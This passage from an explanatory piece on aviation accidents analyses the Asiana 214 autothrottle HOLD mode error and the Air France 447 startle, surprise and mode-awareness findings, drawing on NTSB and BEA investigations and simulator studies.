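Sumwalt describes the result as a paradox. The autothrottle can still activate automatically when the speed gets too low if a pilot has disconnected it with the switch on the levers, but not if it remains connected in HOLD. A pilot would therefore be wrong to assume that leaving the system on gives at least as much protection as switching it off. The board members later disagreed about whether Boeing should change the design.

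### One flight director left on

Seven seconds after the change to HOLD, the pilot flying said "flight director off". On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal routine of switching both flight directors off, then switching the pilot monitoring's back on. Both pilots told investigators that the pilot monitoring had done this. The recorded switch positions show that he turned off only the pilot flying's flight director and left his own on.

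The difference matters because both the autopilot and the flight directors use flight level change. With the autopilot off, the mode can continue as guidance for a pilot flying by hand. While one flight director was on, flight level change and HOLD stayed active. Turning both flight directors off, even briefly, would have cleared flight level change and reset the autothrottle to SPD, with a target of 137 knots. The pilot monitoring could then have turned his own flight director back on without losing speed control.

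Nobody would have noticed the benefit for the next half minute. The aircraft was still flying at about 160 knots, so the levers would have stayed at idle in speed mode too while it slowed. At about 137 knots, speed mode would have moved them forward instead of leaving them at idle as the other mode would.

If the pilot monitoring had completed the routine, he would have restored automatic speed control without knowing that it was gone. Boeing's manuals for 777 crews did not mention the routine, according to the NTSB's slides. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB later asked Asiana to tell crews to switch both flight directors off if they were not following the guidance.

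The bars on the right-hand display still showed the pitch needed to hold 137 knots. With the engines at idle, holding that speed required a steeper descent than the glidepath, so the pilot flying could not have reached the runway by following the bars.

### The right speed at 500 feet

Below 1,000 feet, the aircraft was descending fast to get back to the glidepath. The third pilot called out the sink rate. Lacagnina counts three such calls as the descent reached 1,800 feet per minute, although Gregor's transcript does not identify who made the third call. The pilots slowed the descent in response.

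Asiana required crews to go around unless the approach was stable by 500 feet, with the aircraft on the correct path and speed, set up for landing, descending at a normal rate and using suitable thrust. Flight 214 met the conditions that were easiest to see. It was flying at exactly 137 knots, with the landing gear and flaps in position, and the runway lights showed it only slightly above the glidepath.

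The descent rate and the thrust were both wrong. For a given ground speed, the rate of descent needed to follow a path is

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(path angle)

One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at 137 knots, ignoring wind, a 3-degree path needs

137 × 101.3 × tan 3° ≈ 730 feet per minute

The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, on a path of about 5 degrees. It was crossing the glidepath from above and would be below it within seconds. Its engine fans were turning at 24 percent of their reference speed, compared with the roughly 56 percent needed for a normal approach.

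In the 20 seconds after descending through 1,000 feet, the airplane slowed from 151 knots to the correct speed, 137 knots. In speed mode, the autothrottle would have added thrust at about this point to maintain that speed. But it was in HOLD, so the thrust levers stayed at idle and the airplane kept slowing.

The recorded values also show how much thrust was missing. Between 500 and 124 feet, the aircraft lost 376 feet of height and slowed from 137 to 114 knots, or from 70.5 to 58.6 metres per second. Converted into height, the lost speed was worth

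(70.5² − 58.6²) / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 78 metres, or about 256 feet

Together that is about 632 feet of height in 0.85 nautical miles, or roughly 740 feet per mile. A 3-degree path descends only about 320 feet per mile. With its gear down, flaps out and engines at idle, the aircraft would therefore have had to descend at about 7 degrees to keep its speed. The pilot flying needed more thrust to stay on the glidepath, and without it every correction to the path slowed the aircraft.

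An automatic voice announced "five hundred". A second later the pilot flying asked for the landing checklist, and a second after that the pilot monitoring reported it complete. Neither pilot made the expected callout at 500 feet, according to the NTSB.

The rule required a go-around, but industry statistics quoted by the investigators indicate that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing. Cox believes that the Asiana crew would still have landed safely if they had simply pushed the thrust up to its normal setting at 500 feet.

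### The last 35 seconds

| Time before impact | Height | Speed | Descent rate | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 s | 500 ft | 137 kt | 1,200 ft/min | Three white lights, one red |
| 30 s | 400 ft | 134 kt | 1,100 ft/min | Two white, two red: on the glidepath |
| 26 s | 331 ft | 130 kt | 1,000 ft/min | One white, three red |
| 19 s | 219 ft | 122 kt | 900 ft/min | Four red |
| 11 s | 124 ft | 114 kt | 600 ft/min | Low-speed alert |
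| 7 s | 90 ft | 110 kt | not given | Pilot monitoring says "speed" and adds thrust |
| 3 s | 39 ft | 103 kt | 700 ft/min | Stick shaker active |
| 0 s | Seawall | 106 kt | not given | Impact |

Thirty seconds before impact, the pilot monitoring said "on glide path sir". The aircraft was on the glide path at that moment, but it was descending through it rather than following it. The pilot flying answered "check", and for the next 11 seconds neither pilot spoke.

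The pilot flying remembered seeing one white light and three red at 500 feet, but the reconstruction shows that pattern at 331 feet. He told investigators that he was afraid of failing his training flight if he let all four lights turn red, so he raised the nose. The pitch increased from about 2 degrees nose-up to 4 and then 7, which reduced the descent rate but also slowed the airplane because the engines stayed at idle.

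The pilot flying also described a light that briefly blinded him and made him look down at the instruments, where he noticed that the speed was low. The pilot monitoring did not see any such light. He recalled seeing four red lights and a speed of about 120 knots at 200 feet, and wondering whether the autothrottle was working. The recorded speed at that height supports his account. If his account is right, he knew the speed was low about 18 seconds before impact.

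He did not say so immediately. About a second after the automatic call of "two hundred", he said "it's low" in Korean, and the pilot flying answered "yeah". The remark could have referred to height or speed. Lacagnina writes that the pilot flying apparently took it to mean the glidepath and responded by pulling the nose up further.

The low-speed alert, four chimes with a caution light, came 11 seconds before impact. By then the aircraft was flying ten knots below the speed at which the wake-up feature would have activated. Tests showed that a go-around started at the alert would probably have kept the aircraft from hitting the ground, but a later one had little chance of doing so. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) says Boeing designed the alert to prevent a stall in cruise, and suggests that an alert for approaches may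 also need to account for height and engine response time.

The pilot monitoring said "speed" three and a half seconds after the chimes, and pushed both thrust levers forward less than a second later. Jet engines accelerate slowly from idle. About three seconds after he moved the levers, the fans had reached only about 50 percent, below the 56 percent they would have held on a normal approach. They reached 92 percent as the aircraft struck the seawall, too late to stop the descent. By then the speed had risen only three knots from its lowest value.

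The autothrottle left HOLD about a second and a half after the levers moved. The pilot monitoring called "go around" two seconds before impact, and the pilot flying repeated it with less than a second left.

The main landing gear and the rear fuselage hit the seawall, and the tail broke off. The rest of the aircraft slid along the runway, lifted partly into the air, spun about 330 degrees and came to rest some 2,400 feet from the wall. A fire started in the separated right engine and later spread into the cabin, but 98 percent of the passengers got out without help. Two of the three passengers who died had not been wearing their seatbelts and were thrown out of the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that they would probably have survived had they worn them. Another 40 passengers, eight flight attendants and one pilot suffered serious injuries.

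## Startle and surprise in the first seconds

Psychologists distinguish startle, such as jumping at a loud alarm, from surprise, such as confusion at a reading that makes no sense. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, define surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a more bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Either can occur alone, as when a pilot jumps at a bang they knew was coming or notices a slow change that nobody predicted.

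### How each reaction unfolds

The startle reflex begins within about a tenth of a second. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers close. If the threat seems to persist, a slower stress response raises breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure. Reviewing earlier research, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* that this response favours detecting threats over deliberate thought. Attention narrows, and people have less working memory for planning and decisions.

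Surprise interrupts what a person is doing and makes them look for an explanation. According to Landman and colleagues, people interpret information through a "frame", the set of related knowledge and procedures they are using at the time. A pilot whose frame fits the event can act almost at once. If it doesn't fit, the pilot has to find a better one, which takes effort and is harder under stress. The pilot may end up confused or settle on a wrong frame.

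Startle should therefore have its greatest effect in the first seconds, although the stress that follows can last longer. Surprise continues until the person finds an explanation or believes they have, however long that takes. Automation surprises pilots fairly often, and most surprises on the flight deck are harmless.

### What the investigators attributed to startle

The BEA attributed the abrupt and excessive first pull on Air France 447's side-stick to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the autopilot disconnecting. The pilot flying had no practice in hand-flying at high altitude, and the flight controls were responding in an unusual way, which made matters worse.

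Startle explains the size of this input better than its direction, because the pilot had other reasons to pull back. His display showed a false loss of height, and the nose had dropped by about two degrees in turbulence just before the disconnection. Startle may have turned a small correction for these into a large one.

The two copilots also shared tasks poorly. The BEA concluded that they did not understand the situation when the autopilot disconnected and managed their startle poorly, which left them in a highly emotional state. The pilot flying never stated his intended flight path, and his colleague soon began trying to identify the failure, before the aircraft was under control.

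The investigators did not think startle readily explained why the pilot flying kept pulling. Having found no physical cause, they listed five other possibilities:

- He was concentrating on the roll, the speed or the failure messages and neglected the pitch.
- Under surprise and stress, he began the climb he had wanted before the disconnection, perhaps without fully realizing it.
- The aircraft was at the edge of the cloud layer, and the clear sky attracted him.
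- Trying to make sense of the situation used up the mental capacity he needed to fly.
- Turbulence made it harder for him to feel how the aircraft was responding.

The recordings support some of these explanations better than others. The flying pilot's large side-to-side inputs fit the first, and his repeated talk of climbing fits the second. But when his colleague told him to descend, he agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate climb. The turbulence eased about 25 seconds after the disconnection, so it can't explain why he pulled back again when the continuous stall warning sounded 20 seconds later.

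### Why the disconnection was so surprising

Little happens in cruise, and pilots concentrate less than they do near the ground. The BEA thought the contrast between this calm and a sudden alarm explained much of the surprise. The aircraft was also in cloud at night, so the pilots could not use the horizon to judge what it was doing.

The pilot flying was already uneasy about the weather. The flight was crossing the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator, and he mentioned the crossing when he briefed his colleague at 2:01. The two discussed it again after the captain left, and the pilot flying warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. The captain had treated the crossing as normal and apparently had not noticed that the pilot flying was concerned. The cockpit also smelled of ozone, which the pilot flying did not seem to recognise, and ice crystals were noisily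 hitting the aircraft.

The alarm seemed to confirm this vague worry, which may also have led him toward the wrong explanation. The right wing dropped in a gust in the first two seconds, which fit an expectation of rough air much better than it fit blocked speed probes.

The alarm signaled that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The first dip in the speed reading was brief and easy to miss beside the loud alarm and a red warning. The pilots therefore noticed the disconnection first, and the pilot flying took manual control, as he had learned to do.

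The central display of failure messages did not help much. Three seconds after the disconnection, it gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The BEA thought the messages that followed gave the impression of several failures building up. The crew had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous 15 months, but in that exercise the failure came shortly after take-off, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded.

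The copilots remarked on the faulty speed indications, which were an important part of the explanation, but they seem to have treated them as one of several problems. The BEA concluded that the copilots probably never understood that they had simply lost three sources of airspeed.

### Other crews with the same failure

The investigators asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. They considered surprise three seconds after the disconnection a natural reaction, not specific to these pilots. Of nine Air France captains who reported similar incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, two warned that the failure could be destabilising, partly because a crew had to work out what it meant.

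The BEA compared how crews responded in 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and closely related A340s. The autopilot disconnected itself in all of them. None of the crews showed any sign of applying the memorised procedure, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. But all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and a distinct control input set it off in only one of these.

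A fourteenth case, for which the investigators had no crew report, looked much more like Air France 447. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. During the next four minutes, the nose rose as high as 13 degrees, the angle of attack reached 10 degrees, and the load on the aircraft varied between 1.96 g and −0.26 g. However, the crew responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

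The TAM flight, which the BEA cited as another example of startle, suggests that the first pull on flight 447 was within the range of what airline pilots do when this failure surprises them. The comparison doesn't explain why the crew of flight 447 kept pulling while the TAM crew pushed. The 13 milder cases don't show how often a crew would lose control, because the investigators chose them for their available data and some of the recordings lacked important measurements.

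### Expected and unexpected stalls in the simulator

Simulators let researchers give pilots the same emergency with and without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams did this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013) and found that pilots responded more slowly to an event they did not expect and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. But the paper does not report checking how surprised the pilots were, as Landman and colleagues pointed out when they designed their own experiment.

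In one simulator study, 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours heard a 20-minute briefing on stalls and then practised recovering from eight dangerous situations. They repeated the last one until they could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge.

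In the expected version, the researchers told the pilots they would stall as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and a study of sensory illusions had begun. The stall started about five seconds before the landmark, while they were looking away from their instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots flew the expected version first, and the rest started with the surprise version.

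| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push enough to end the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 pilots met fewer of these criteria and none met more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay came from looking away. The average height loss increased from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. Every pilot recovered safely.

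The fall from 16 to 6 seems the result closest to Air France 447, but the criterion was strict. A pilot who pushed fully forward while rolling hard did not meet it, so pilots who failed it did not necessarily pull back. The experiment shows that surprise can disrupt a procedure that pilots practised only minutes earlier. It did not reproduce a long pull into a stall, and it compared complete surprise with unusually full warning, since pilots in the expected version knew what would happen and when.

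The FAA ran a larger test as part of a project on stall training. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe the test in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*. Forty-five airline pilots flew an approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport in a Boeing 737 simulator. The researchers had briefed them on the stall-recovery procedure but told them this flight was only for familiarisation. At 2,100 feet, with the autopilot flying, a tailwind built up to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

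All 45 pilots agreed afterward that the event had surprised them, 37 of them strongly. They all eventually recovered, but only 10 followed the whole recovery procedure correctly, and 19 kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. Eleven tried to escape the stall by adding thrust before they lowered the nose. One pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose, then pushed it down only intermittently. His aircraft banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, while a pilot who followed the procedure lost 610 feet.

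These errors look more like those on flight 447, where the pilot flying also responded to a stall warning with full thrust and a raised nose. But surprise may not have caused all of them. The FAA test did not include an expected version of the same stall. Many of the pilots also performed poorly on their first announced practice stall, so they may not have learned the new procedure well enough. Landman's results are stronger evidence for the effect of surprise, because each pilot flew both the expected and the unexpected stall.

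### Startle and mental speed

Most of this research concerns surprise, but Chen and colleagues tried to separate its effects from those of startle. They had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone through eight short scenarios, six of which contained an unusual event. During each scenario, the pilots heard a series of digits and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Slower answers suggested they had less mental capacity to spare. After each flight, they completed questionnaires that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

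| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Extra time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s |
| Flap failure | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 s |
| Shifting cargo | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s |
| Main flight display goes dark | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 s |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s |

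The lightning strike was the most startling event, but on average it slowed the pilots' answers no more than a normal take-off did, and the slowing faded quickly. Pilots answered most slowly after the three failures they had to correct by hand, and this slowing lasted for all 28 seconds measured.

Startle still had a small effect of its own. After the researchers adjusted for differences between scenarios and between pilots, each extra point on the startle scale went with answers 49 milliseconds slower, or about a fifth of a second over the whole scale. They found no such link for surprise, perhaps because none of the events was very hard to explain. A side task may also not measure the main harm of surprise, which in Landman's experiment appeared in the recovery itself.

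The direction of cause and effect isn't certain either. The pilots rated their startle after the flight, and those who had struggled with an event may have remembered it as more startling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real danger would probably cause a much stronger reaction than a simulator. More experienced pilots slowed down less, though this doesn't by itself show that training protects against startle.

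Other recent experiments have produced conflicting results. According to Chen and colleagues, a laboratory study by Duchevet and colleagues (2025) also found that startle impaired performance and that surprise had no distinct effect. Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) found no impairment after startle, and slightly better performance when the mental task was demanding. Their volunteers had only one task and faced no apparent danger, so they may have compensated for the startle more easily than a pilot could.

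### Can investigators identify startle afterwards?

Researchers can detect startle as it happens by recording the blink reflex, pupils, heartbeat or sweating. These measurements don't always match each other or what people report. In Landman's experiment, pilots said the unexpected stall startled them more than the expected one, and their skin response was stronger. But their heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both cases.

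The BEA had no such measurements and could not ask the pilots. It had their voices, their control inputs and a reconstruction of most of what they saw and heard. It inferred startle largely from an abrupt, excessive input after a sudden alarm. This is plausible, but the reasoning may be circular if the input is both the evidence for startle and what startle is supposed to explain. The TAM case does not solve this problem, because its evidence was of the same kind.

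The term "startle" is also used loosely. The BEA attributed the pilot's first large roll input to surprise and his simultaneous pitch input to startle, without explaining the difference. The questionnaire that Chen and colleagues used covers flinching, but also fear, anger, stress and frustration, so it measures something broader than the startle reflex, perhaps closer to the "emotional shock" in the BEA report.

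Startle implies a particular time course, so it is still more than a label for an unexplained error. The first pull fits that time course, but the later pulling needs some further cause, such as stress or a mistaken belief about what the aircraft was doing. Neither startle nor surprise by itself predicts whether a pilot will push or pull.

### Asiana 214: surprise came late

Asiana 214's change to HOLD was unlikely to startle anyone. It came without an alarm, and the pilots were still making routine callouts 30 seconds before impact.

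The aircraft lost speed gradually, and Landman and colleagues say gradual events can surprise people without startling them. If the pilot monitoring's account is right, his surprise began about 18 seconds before impact, when he started to wonder about the autothrottle. The bright light that the pilot flying remembered could have startled him, but the problem had begun much earlier.

The pilot monitoring added thrust about four seconds after the low-speed alert. The surprised pilots in Landman's experiment took about as long to respond on average, though the tasks were too different for a precise comparison.

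The four-second delay on Asiana 214 eliminated most of the chance of a successful go-around. The same delay would have mattered much less on Air France 447, which would have stayed close to its altitude if its pilots had left the controls alone for that long.

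## Mode awareness: what the crews believed the automation was doing

Pilots who supervise automation act on what they believe it is doing. Nadine Sarter, a human factors professor at the University of Michigan, testified at the NTSB's hearing on Asiana 214 that mode error is one of the most common errors with automated flight systems, according to AIN's *NTSB Probes Pilot's Use of Autothrottles in Asiana Crash* (2013). A pilot makes a mode error by taking an action that would be right in the mode they think is active but is wrong in the actual one. To avoid this, pilots need mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active and what the system will do next.

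Sarter and David Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that automation was changing the usual form of mode errors. On a simple device, people make these errors by acting, as when someone types a password with caps lock on. But some automatic systems change modes by themselves or as a side effect of another input, so people can also go wrong by doing nothing, because they don't know they need to step in. The pilot flying Asiana 214 made both kinds of error. He selected flight level change to descend faster, which started a climb, and then left the thrust levers at idle for more than a minute.

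### What the Asiana pilots expected

All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and hold the approach speed, Cox writes. None could remember the thrust lever positions or engine power in the last minutes. The pilot flying said he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed, according to FlightGlobal. Claims Journal (2014) quotes a summary of his interview, in which he said the autothrottle should have come out of idle before the aircraft got below its minimum landing speed, which was "the theory at least, as he understood it."

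These accounts describe two slightly different beliefs. A pilot who expected the autothrottle to hold 137 knots could have seen that something was wrong soon after the speed fell below that, about 35 seconds before impact. If the pilot was instead counting on automatic protection at the minimum speed, there was no clear reason to doubt it until the speed fell below 124 knots, about 21 seconds before impact. The second belief more easily explains why nobody reacted when the speed first dropped a few knots too low.

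The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying had a faulty mental model of the system. He misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of speed in flight level change mode, and what happens if a pilot overrides the thrust levers in that mode. He also didn't know the limits of the wake-up feature.

Much of what he believed was true. The 777's autothrottle keeps the aircraft from getting too slow in almost all settings, even if a pilot has switched it off. Pilots would rarely have seen the exception in ordinary flying, because it showed only when they were in the wrong mode and also let the speed decay. His experience on the Airbus A320 may have strengthened the belief. He had been an A320 captain since 2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and in normal law that aircraft automatically applies full thrust if the angle of attack gets too high.

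### Where the manuals and training left a gap

Cox found gaps in the training. Boeing's operating manual was "less than clear" about the exception, and the training slides did not mention it. In the simulator, pilots saw the wake-up feature work but did not see how HOLD could prevent it. Robert Sumwalt, however, writes in Informa Markets that Boeing's manuals did not mention the situation at all.

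According to Cox, the pilot flying had nevertheless heard about the exception from an Asiana instructor, who had run into it several times on approaches and taught his students about it. But nobody put the instructor's warning into the company's manuals or asked Boeing for clarification. Sumwalt adds that the ground instructor who taught the pilot's class did not understand the exception himself. If both accounts are right, the pilot heard a single spoken warning that the rest of his course did not support.

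Pilots at other airlines had the same gap in their knowledge. AIN's *Asiana 214*, an account of the NTSB's June 2014 board meeting, reports that other 777 operators had told Sumwalt their pilots did not understand HOLD well. The head of 777 training at a large US airline told him the same thing. These enquiries were informal, so they don't show how many pilots misunderstood the mode. Cox also writes that many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could become dormant.

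The pilot flying was also new to the aircraft. He had made his first 777 flight with an instructor on 16 June, less than three weeks before the accident. But more time might not have corrected this mistake, because the instructor beside him had about 3,200 hours on the 777 and expected the same thing of the autothrottle.

NTSB investigator Bill English told the hearing that Boeing's training manual recommended against using flight level change after the final approach fix, where an aircraft begins its final descent to the runway. A pilot who followed this advice would have been much less likely to encounter the exception close to the ground, even without knowing how the exception worked.

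### The callout nobody made

Pilots select modes on a panel below the windscreen, but the active mode appears on a separate mode display. A pilot who presses a button can easily assume that it did what they wanted. One purpose of callouts is to catch this mistake. The pilot who changes a mode says so, which prompts the other pilot to check the display.

The pilot flying did not call out "flight level change". The NTSB found that the crew had not consistently followed Asiana's rules on selections and callouts during the flight, and thought this was the likely reason. The pilot monitoring was probably attending to the flaps, so he had little chance of noticing the new mode without the callout.

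With the callout, he would at least have known why the aircraft was starting to climb. He might have suggested returning to vertical speed mode, which would have restored automatic speed control. But he would have had to act quickly, because the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the mode changed.

A callout of HOLD would probably have helped less. The crew had read out the same word less than four minutes earlier, when it was harmless. All three pilots also believed that the autothrottle would engage if the speed got too low, so they could have read HOLD correctly and still seen no reason to worry.

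### The dispute over Boeing's design

In its submission to the NTSB, Asiana acknowledged that the crew had failed to monitor and maintain a safe speed, but argued that inconsistent autothrottle logic had contributed to this failure by disabling the minimum-speed protection (AIN, *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design*, 2014). The airline also called the warning that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed "inadequate" and said the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery on approach.

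The complaint about the low-speed alert has the strongest support, since the NTSB was also concerned that the alert did not suit an approach. The complaint about the warning is also reasonable, since the only direct sign of the mode change was one green word, boxed for ten seconds. Whether the logic was inconsistent depends on what a pilot should expect from an autothrottle that is still on.

Boeing's practical reason for HOLD was that it let pilots adjust the thrust without disconnecting the autothrottle. That explains why the levers should stay where a pilot puts them at a normal speed. It is a weaker reason for leaving them at idle when the aircraft is more than eight knots below its reference landing speed, because few pilots would choose idle thrust at that speed.

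Boeing also argued more broadly that pilots remain responsible for the flight when they use automation. The Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* quotes John Cashman, a former chief 777 pilot at Boeing, who told the hearing that automation is there "to aid the pilot, not replace the pilot". Bob Myers, who led Boeing's flight deck engineering, said that pilots have to monitor critical information on final approach, and that no flight parameters are more critical than glidepath and airspeed.

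Regulators had questioned the logic before the accident. In 2010 Eugene Arnold, an FAA test pilot, was flying a Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle. He had started a descent in flight level change when he had to avoid other traffic, and the autothrottle went into HOLD. He expected it to resume controlling speed as the plane slowed, but it did not. He later told investigators this was "a less-than-desirable feature", according to Lincoln Daily News. The European Aviation Safety Agency called the behaviour an "inconsistency" in a report to the FAA before the 787's certification in 2011, and suggested a change to avoid confusing pilots. Boeing replied that regulators had already certified the autothrottle and that it had caused no problems in service. It kept the design but added clearer guidance to the 787's manual.

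Both sides can cite Arnold's flight. He was a professional test pilot with about 500 hours on the 777, so his mistake is good evidence that the logic was hard to learn. But he noticed the speed falling, as Boeing expected pilots to do, although he was not trying to land at the time. He let it keep falling only to see what would happen.

The argument continued at the board meeting, where Sumwalt said he did not think the accident was "a case of crew competency", because the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do. Cox pointed out that all of Boeing's widebody aircraft had used the same logic since the 767 entered service in the early 1980s. That record suggests that crews nearly always avoid the trap or notice it in time, but it doesn't show that they understand it.

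The NTSB's probable cause for the Asiana 214 crash cited crew errors, including the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the inadequate monitoring of airspeed. Among the contributing factors, the NTSB listed "complexities" of the autothrottle and flight director systems that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, and said these had made mode error more likely. This wording could mean that the system was too complex or only that pilots needed a better explanation of it. Elsewhere in its summary, the NTSB asked for both a simpler design and better training. Boeing strongly rejected the finding about complexity (Thomas, 2014, *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*).

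### Air France 447: failure messages without a cause

On Air France 447, several functions switched themselves off at once, and the pilots had to work out why. The A330's central failure display showed that the autopilot and autothrust had disconnected and that the flight controls were in alternate law. According to the BEA, the pilots received no message that the computers had rejected the measured speeds, which had caused all of these changes.

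The aircraft's computers detected more about the failure than the crew's displays showed. One set had detected disagreement between the measured airspeeds, and another had detected a sudden drop in measured airspeed typical of several blocked probes. The automatic maintenance messages sent to Air France included one that named the Pitot probes, but the pilots' display showed no equivalent message.

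Air France's training booklet on unreliable airspeed taught crews to expect the A330 to display a message about a failure or false information, except in unusual cases. Crews also learned to read these messages as soon as the flight path was under control, because the messages should help them decide what to do. But the display had only seven lines, and on Flight 447 the computers reordered the messages by priority as new ones arrived, so the list kept changing while the pilot monitoring was reading it.

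His actions suggest that he was looking for a cause and could not settle on one. He switched on the wing anti-icing, perhaps because he suspected severe icing. Later he changed the source of his colleague's speed data and also of the attitude data, although the attitude data was correct. When he told the pilot flying "according to all three you're climbing", he seemed to be checking the altimeters against each other before he trusted them. His early remark that they had lost the speeds could have meant the airspeed itself or the reference speeds normally marked on the speed scale.

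Crews also had to judge which procedure applied. Air France had split Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed into memorised actions, for failures that dangerously affected the flight, and a checklist for other cases. After several incidents in 2008, the airline asked Airbus about the procedure. Airbus answered that the memorised actions were only for situations in which safety was compromised, and that this was not the case in cruise. A crew could therefore have diagnosed the failure correctly and still have been unsure whether to carry out the memorised actions.

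Investigators of an earlier crash had already recommended a specific warning for unreliable airspeed. In February 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by Birgenair crashed off the Dominican Republic after something, probably insects, blocked one of its Pitot probes. The captain's display falsely showed 350 knots, which led the autopilot to raise the nose and the autothrottle to reduce thrust. The crew then received overspeed and stall warnings at the same time.

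Such a warning would probably have made it easier for the Air France crew to identify the failure, but it's less clear that it would have saved them. The 13 other crews whose responses the BEA compared all kept control, with no sign that they used the memorised procedure. The missing diagnosis helps explain why the pilots on flight 447 were so confused, but not, by itself, why the pilot flying pulled back.

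### A flight director that asked for a climb

While the pilots were looking for a cause, the flight director bars reappeared whenever two speed sources agreed, but in a different mode from before. The BEA reconstructed the sequence from the recorded data.

| Time since disconnection | Flight director bars | Vertical target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 s | Visible | Cruise altitude |
| 3–12 s | Gone | None |
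| 12–16 s | Visible | Return to cruise altitude |
| 16–21 s | Gone | None |
| 21–31 s | Visible | Climb at 6,000 ft/min |
| 31–37 s | Gone | None |
| 37–38 s | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft/min |
| 38–42 s | Gone | None |
| 42–95 s | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft/min |

The bars were visible on at least one of the two main displays for 68 of the 92 seconds after they first disappeared. They also returned briefly at least twice later in the flight.

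The first climb target was close to the aircraft's existing climb rate. The flight director was now showing the pilot the pitch that would keep him climbing at about that rate, instead of guiding him back to 35,000 feet. At first this still meant lowering the nose, and his inputs were consistent with that. When the bars came back 42 seconds after the disconnection, the target was 1,400 feet per minute but the actual climb had slowed to about half that, so the horizontal bar indicated a higher nose position. The continuous stall warning began four seconds later.

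Neither pilot read out the new mode. Only the mode display showed it, and at the time the pilot flying was struggling with the controls while his colleague worked through the failure messages. The flight director bars are green, sit in the centre of the attitude display and look the same in every vertical mode. The BEA thought their disappearance may even have made them more believable when they returned. If the bars vanish when the data are bad, a pilot can reasonably assume that the data are good when they come back.

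The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the flight director bars after the stall warning, perhaps believing they would keep him at his cruising level. The recorded pitch partly supports this, because it stayed close to the commanded value, though it was slightly higher on average. The bars cannot have started the climb, because the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute before the first climb target appeared. But they may have helped to keep the nose up when he most needed to lower it.

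The memorised actions for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight directors. But a crew that judged the situation not dangerous and went straight to Air France's checklist got no reminder to switch them off.

### Did the pilot flying know that stall protection was gone?

If the pilot flying believed that the computers would still prevent a stall, as they do in normal law, then pulling back on the sidestick was a mode error in Sarter's sense.

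The BEA thought the pilot flying might not have fully understood the change to alternate law. He heard his colleague read it out, but he still had to work out what it meant for his next input. The failure message, "PROT LOST", was imprecise because it appears for every version of alternate law, although some versions keep reduced protection against stalling and overspeed, and all of them keep the limit on load factor. The main display showed the loss as amber crosses and a small red flag beside the speed scale.

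The stick was little help to him, because the aircraft responded in pitch almost as it did in normal law. His training may not have helped much either. The two copilots' stall exercises on the A320 had concentrated on how the protections worked in normal law, and when they practised an approach to a stall in alternate law, they knew it was coming. The BEA refers to a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. A stall warning would have made little sense to a pilot who believed this.

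He selected full thrust in response to the warning, which is evidence against this explanation because it suggests that he took the warning seriously, at least at first. He may also have known that protection was gone but misjudged how close the stall was, since the margin at high altitude is only a few degrees. The recordings don't show which explanation is correct.

### Why pilots miss mode changes

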